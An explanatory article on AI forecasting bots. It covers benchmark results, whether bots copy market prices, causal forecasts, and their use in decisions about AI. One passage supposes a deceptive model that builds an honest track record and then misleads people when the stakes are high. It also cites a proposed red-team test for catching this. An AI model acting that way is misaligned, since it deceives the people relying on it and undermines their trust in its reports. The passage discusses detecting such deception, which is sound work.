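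Good Judgment also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, look like data lookups, unlike the messy problems its clients bring. It says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

### Are the bots copying the market?

The most damaging objection is that bots may just copy market prices. ForecastBench's main leaderboard allows bots to see a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and they matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and concluded that copying the price works but reveals little about a model's abilities.

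GPT-4.5 was not one of the systems in the July announcement, though, so its behavior doesn't settle whether Cassi's system was copying. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the whole leaderboard using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the few that would look good by luck alone.

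Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters were given, but the statistical test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, which made the test slightly harder. Dominus also calculated what a bot would have scored by repeating the older price it was shown, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than that.

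Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to beating the market convincingly, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's, respectively. Each passes an ordinary significance test when considered alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had come top on what must have been mostly the same forecasts used in the test.

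On ForecastBench's Brier Index (higher is better), the scores for market questions in August 2026 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Market score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Pure copying can't explain Cassi's position, because a copier would have scored almost six points lower. Even copying the newer price would have scored only 72.3. Cassi's system may still have started from the price and adjusted it, but so did the superforecasters. They saw a price for every market question, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". The comparison is fair in that respect, and it measures how much each could add to an existing market forecast.

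The first two rows matter more for questions that no market covers. Without the market price, the simple models did barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models had no search tools, and a full bot should lose much less accuracy without the price, as Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster did. Still, a high rank on this half of ForecastBench is weak evidence of how well a bot would do without a crowd forecast to use. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence, although a bot with a search engine can sometimes find a related market.

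### The Federal Reserve test

Interest rate decisions are another test of whether a bot can improve on a market, because traders bet heavily on them. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onward. The comparison was a backtest with controls against leakage.

The AI system did about as well as the market and no better. Its explanations suggest that this was because it based its forecasts on market expectations. Before the September 2025 meeting, it named two trackers of those expectations as its starting points, and for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on such trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

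Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices at predicting Federal Reserve rate decisions in 2024–2025, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market*. In September 2025, before the Fed cut rates, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90% before catching up.

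That example is less impressive than it looks. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by forecasting 100%. Under Metaculus's log score, a single wrong forecast of 100% would have received an infinite penalty. The Fed also has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers fewer than twenty decisions, many of them easy to predict.

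Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers cannot resist a market overreaction. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung toward expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. But that episode predates the period of the Financial Times test, so it shows superforecasters beating a market, not what a current bot would have done.

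## Would accurate forecasters improve decisions about AI?

Supporters of forecasting bots think that many of the worst outcomes of the AI transition would come from avoidable mistakes, and that better forecasts would prevent some of them. Lukas Finnveden makes this case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024). He believes that hardly any powerful people want AI to seize control, but that many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about an AI takeover, he would cut his estimate of its probability by more than half.

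### The case for building them early

Decision-makers will struggle to keep their beliefs up to date if AI changes every few months. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so institutions save them for a few important questions. Forecasting bots are cheap and fast enough to inform many more decisions.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt add that a trusted system with a strong track record could bring rivals' expectations closer together. Two governments that disagree about the danger of a new model might both accept a forecast from a bot that has been right about other things. Phan and colleagues similarly hoped their own bot could act as a neutral third party and temper extreme positions. They also wanted bots to quantify risks that experts notice before the public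 does, such as China stealing an OpenAI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

Finnveden gives a political reason to start early. People are more willing to invest in a forecasting method while they still expect it to support what they already believe. Once a bot has predicted that a party's main policy will fail, the party has a reason to attack the bot.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also think that getting a tool a few months earlier could matter a great deal, because it might then arrive before the dangerous capability it is meant to help with. But they concede that outsiders can do little to speed up the most obviously profitable applications, and forecasting may now be one of them. One founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Philanthropists can probably add more by working on policy questions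 that nobody bets on.

In his July article for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that chatbots could also use forecasts to give opinions on controversial questions, relying on whatever method has scored best on forecasting benchmarks. Companies train chatbots not to take sides on these questions, which keeps them from being partisan but also denies people advice where they may need it most. Under his proposal, a model asked how to vote would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and let the user decide which is better.

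This division of labor is attractive because the user supplies the values and the bot supplies only predictions, which people can test. But they can test these predictions only in part, because only one candidate will win and the forecast about the other's presidency can never be scored.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Most policy questions have the same structure as the voting question. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast estimates how much an action would change the probability of an event. Officials usually need the causal forecast, and the two can differ a lot.

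Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes even if the Democrats would not harm the economy. A bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republican president, and it might continue into 2027.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whichever party wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of staying bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who read the 20-point gap as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because the true effect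 is zero.

The people Alexander spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the invented example, a bot would compare a Democratic win with a Republican win, first in a bad 2026 economy and then in a good one, and the gap disappears in both cases. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would want to forecast but a bot could at modest cost. At least one company already does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

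The method only works if the bot includes the right variables. If it leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, its answer will be misleading. Adding variables can also cause errors. If the bot holds fixed something the new government would change, such as tax rates, its answer will miss part of the effect the voter is asking about.

Bots may also be bad at the conditional forecasts this method needs. Alexander reports that the institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they didn't entirely understand the concept. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement. They thought bots were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether bots were better than an average smart person. A new benchmark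 should make this clearer within months.

The institute plans to test causal forecasting with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see how often each outcome occurs, then change only one thing and replay it again to measure how much the change mattered. This gives them a true answer for scoring causal forecasts, which they can't get from history.

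Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both. The drop could easily be larger in the real world, because a saved game contains every fact that affects the outcome, while an official deciding whether to restrict a model doesn't know which facts are missing.

### The record of forecasts about AI

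Even ordinary forecasts about AI have been poor. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated progress on all four AI measures it compared. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

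| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Those forecasts looked up to three years ahead, but much shorter ones have failed too. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September.

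Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

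Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is a special problem, because even good forecasters can miss. That is a reasonable explanation for any single failure, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and critics naturally remember those times.

It is less convincing for the tournament, where all four misses were in the same direction. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, since the same general improvement in AI drove them all. But the chance of all four still can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

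The same people weren't bad forecasters in general. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Someone could easily tell a bot to extend the trend, but they would still have to decide which trend. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he assumed a rate between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress after it.

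These are mostly human failures, and a bot in 2026 can read news that nobody had in 2022. But Alexander says that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. That isn't surprising, because bots rely heavily on published expert opinion and market prices, so they will repeat an error that most of their sources share.

The questions that matter may also be changing. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by extending graphs of technical progress, while the course of AI now depends more on politics, geopolitics and the economy. In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents, but wrongly predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. The later scenario *AI 2027* had China centralizing its AI companies by mid-2026, which didn't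 happen. A shift toward politics might favor the bots, which have done well on short-term political questions. That strength helps much less with a question such as how voters will react to the first serious AI accident, which has no date and few precedents.

### Does a good record carry over?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy so far on short-term questions and their concern about existential risk were all close to zero. This suggests that short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. Two governments that disagree about long-term danger therefore couldn't settle the matter by consulting whoever has the best record of forecasting events a month ahead.

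Finnveden anticipated this difficulty. He expects developers to have plenty of training data for forecasts about tomorrow's news, less for forecasts of one to twelve months, and no usable outcomes for anything beyond a year. He suggests using the one-to-twelve-month questions to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate forecasts, then applying those lessons to longer-range questions. People have to be able to understand the lessons, such as "arguments from analogy do badly", because nobody can check directly whether they still hold ten years out. He also suggests training models only on old data and asking them to predict what came next.

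Alexander ran into the same problem. He asked two bots how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's bot gave a probability of 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably one the bots aren't good at, and pointed out that AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the bots the first time their forecasts challenged his worldview.

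His reason for rejecting them is good, given the record above. But it would apply equally to a forecast he liked, and it applies to many of the decisions for which supporters most want to use the bots.

To decide whether to fund a campaign for a treaty, a funder also needs more than the 1%: a causal forecast of how much the campaign would change the treaty's chances. Raising the chance from 1% to 3% could be an excellent use of money, but a campaign for a treaty with a 60% chance would be a waste if it left that chance unchanged. If funders give up because a forecast is low, they may help make it true. Phan and colleagues list self-fulfilling forecasts among the limitations of their bot, along with the neglect of unlikely but severe risks.

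### Would officials use them?

The clearest uses so far are commercial, such as trading on prediction and financial markets. In July 2026, Alexander treated government use as still to come, predicting that defense analysts would "probably" cite bots in their presentations. He also repeated a suggestion from a reviewer with little inside information that AI companies already take strategic advice from unreleased models. This is close to rumor, but if it is true, the companies would understand the situation better than the governments regulating them. Finnveden wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong forecasting tools at about the same time so that they can check one another.

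Human forecasting never became standard practice in government, which is a reason to doubt that forecasting bots will. Finnveden guesses that forecasting techniques are useful, but not useful enough for an outsider to beat experienced professionals, and that professions are slow to change their habits. He expects bots to have an easier time, since people already measure AI numerically and its other advantages will push institutions to adopt it. He still weakly favors developing the tools outside government first, because working with officials involves more friction.

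Alexander is more pessimistic about the public. He thinks governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that one more expert will stop them. He often sees well-informed people post claims that a quick check with a chatbot would have corrected. He hopes that a record of accurate forecasts over many years might build trust.

Officials could also trust the bots too much. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities from AI can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Alexander expects people to accept an estimate of "11%" from a machine that they would call falsely precise from a person. That would help adoption whether or not the estimate is right.

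Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, raises a different objection, that people often learn more from making a forecast than from reading one. A scenario exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possibilities together, and Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. An official who only receives a probability misses these benefits, but a ministry could keep some of them by having staff write down their own forecasts before seeing the bot's.

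### Biased forecasts and markets as a check

Harford also worries that some of the world's most powerful companies would control the systems behind these forecasts, since people often make predictions to influence what happens. The conflict of interest is especially clear for questions about AI, where a company may benefit if legislators believe its model's prediction that a safety law will fail or eliminate thousands of jobs.

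Bias could also come from governments, or enter unintentionally through the training data. Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators test for bias by asking a model pairs of similar questions, only one of which involves something its developer cares about, and checking whether the answer to that one is more evasive or relies on different sources. This test would be easy to adapt to forecasts about regulation.

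Alexander's preferred safeguard is the prediction market. If bots from different companies disagree, people can follow the one that wins money from the others, or use the market price instead. Bots also make forecasting labor so cheap that hundreds of them could bet on questions too obscure to attract human experts.

Checking the bots' forecasts against market prices should work for elections and other events that resolve soon. It won't catch a bias in causal forecasts, because a market can pay out only on what people can observe. The check is also weaker if the bots take their forecasts from the market, since their agreement with the price then adds little evidence.

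A deliberately deceptive model would be harder to catch. It could build what looks like an excellent track record by forecasting honestly on thousands of ordinary questions, and mislead people only when the stakes were high. Finnveden suggests having a team make a model's forecasts as subtly misleading as possible, then checking whether people who rely on its advice notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, he would assume that a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could fool them too.

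### Is there room above the human level?

Some supporters expect bots to become much better forecasters than any human, which would strengthen the case for relying on them. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple software. They argue that these events involve a lot of chance that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that trained humans are already close to the limit of accuracy.

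Alexander says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a reply to Daniel Reeves, he puts the odds at 70–30 that AI will go far beyond humans. Reeves co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on movie revenues.

His main reply is that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. On Metaculus, the Pro forecasters beat that baseline by about 0.13. World events are therefore much more predictable than football games, though this doesn't show how much a machine could improve on the human forecasts.

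Alexander estimates this using analogies, including how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. If a market gives a 50% probability to something that will happen, he calculates that the best possible AI would forecast between 54% and 62%. On Metaculus's head-to-head score, the AI would lead by roughly 8 to 22 points, and the top of that range is about as large as the Pros' lead over the bots in mid-2025. But he calls some of the arithmetic napkin math that relied increasingly on AI, and nobody knows whether forecasting resembles chess in this respect.

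Alexander also suggests that questions about AI might have unusually little irreducible uncertainty. He thinks someone who fully understood both AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems doubtful if Nardo is right about politics, because the answer would also depend on laws not yet written and on how voters respond to the first large layoffs.
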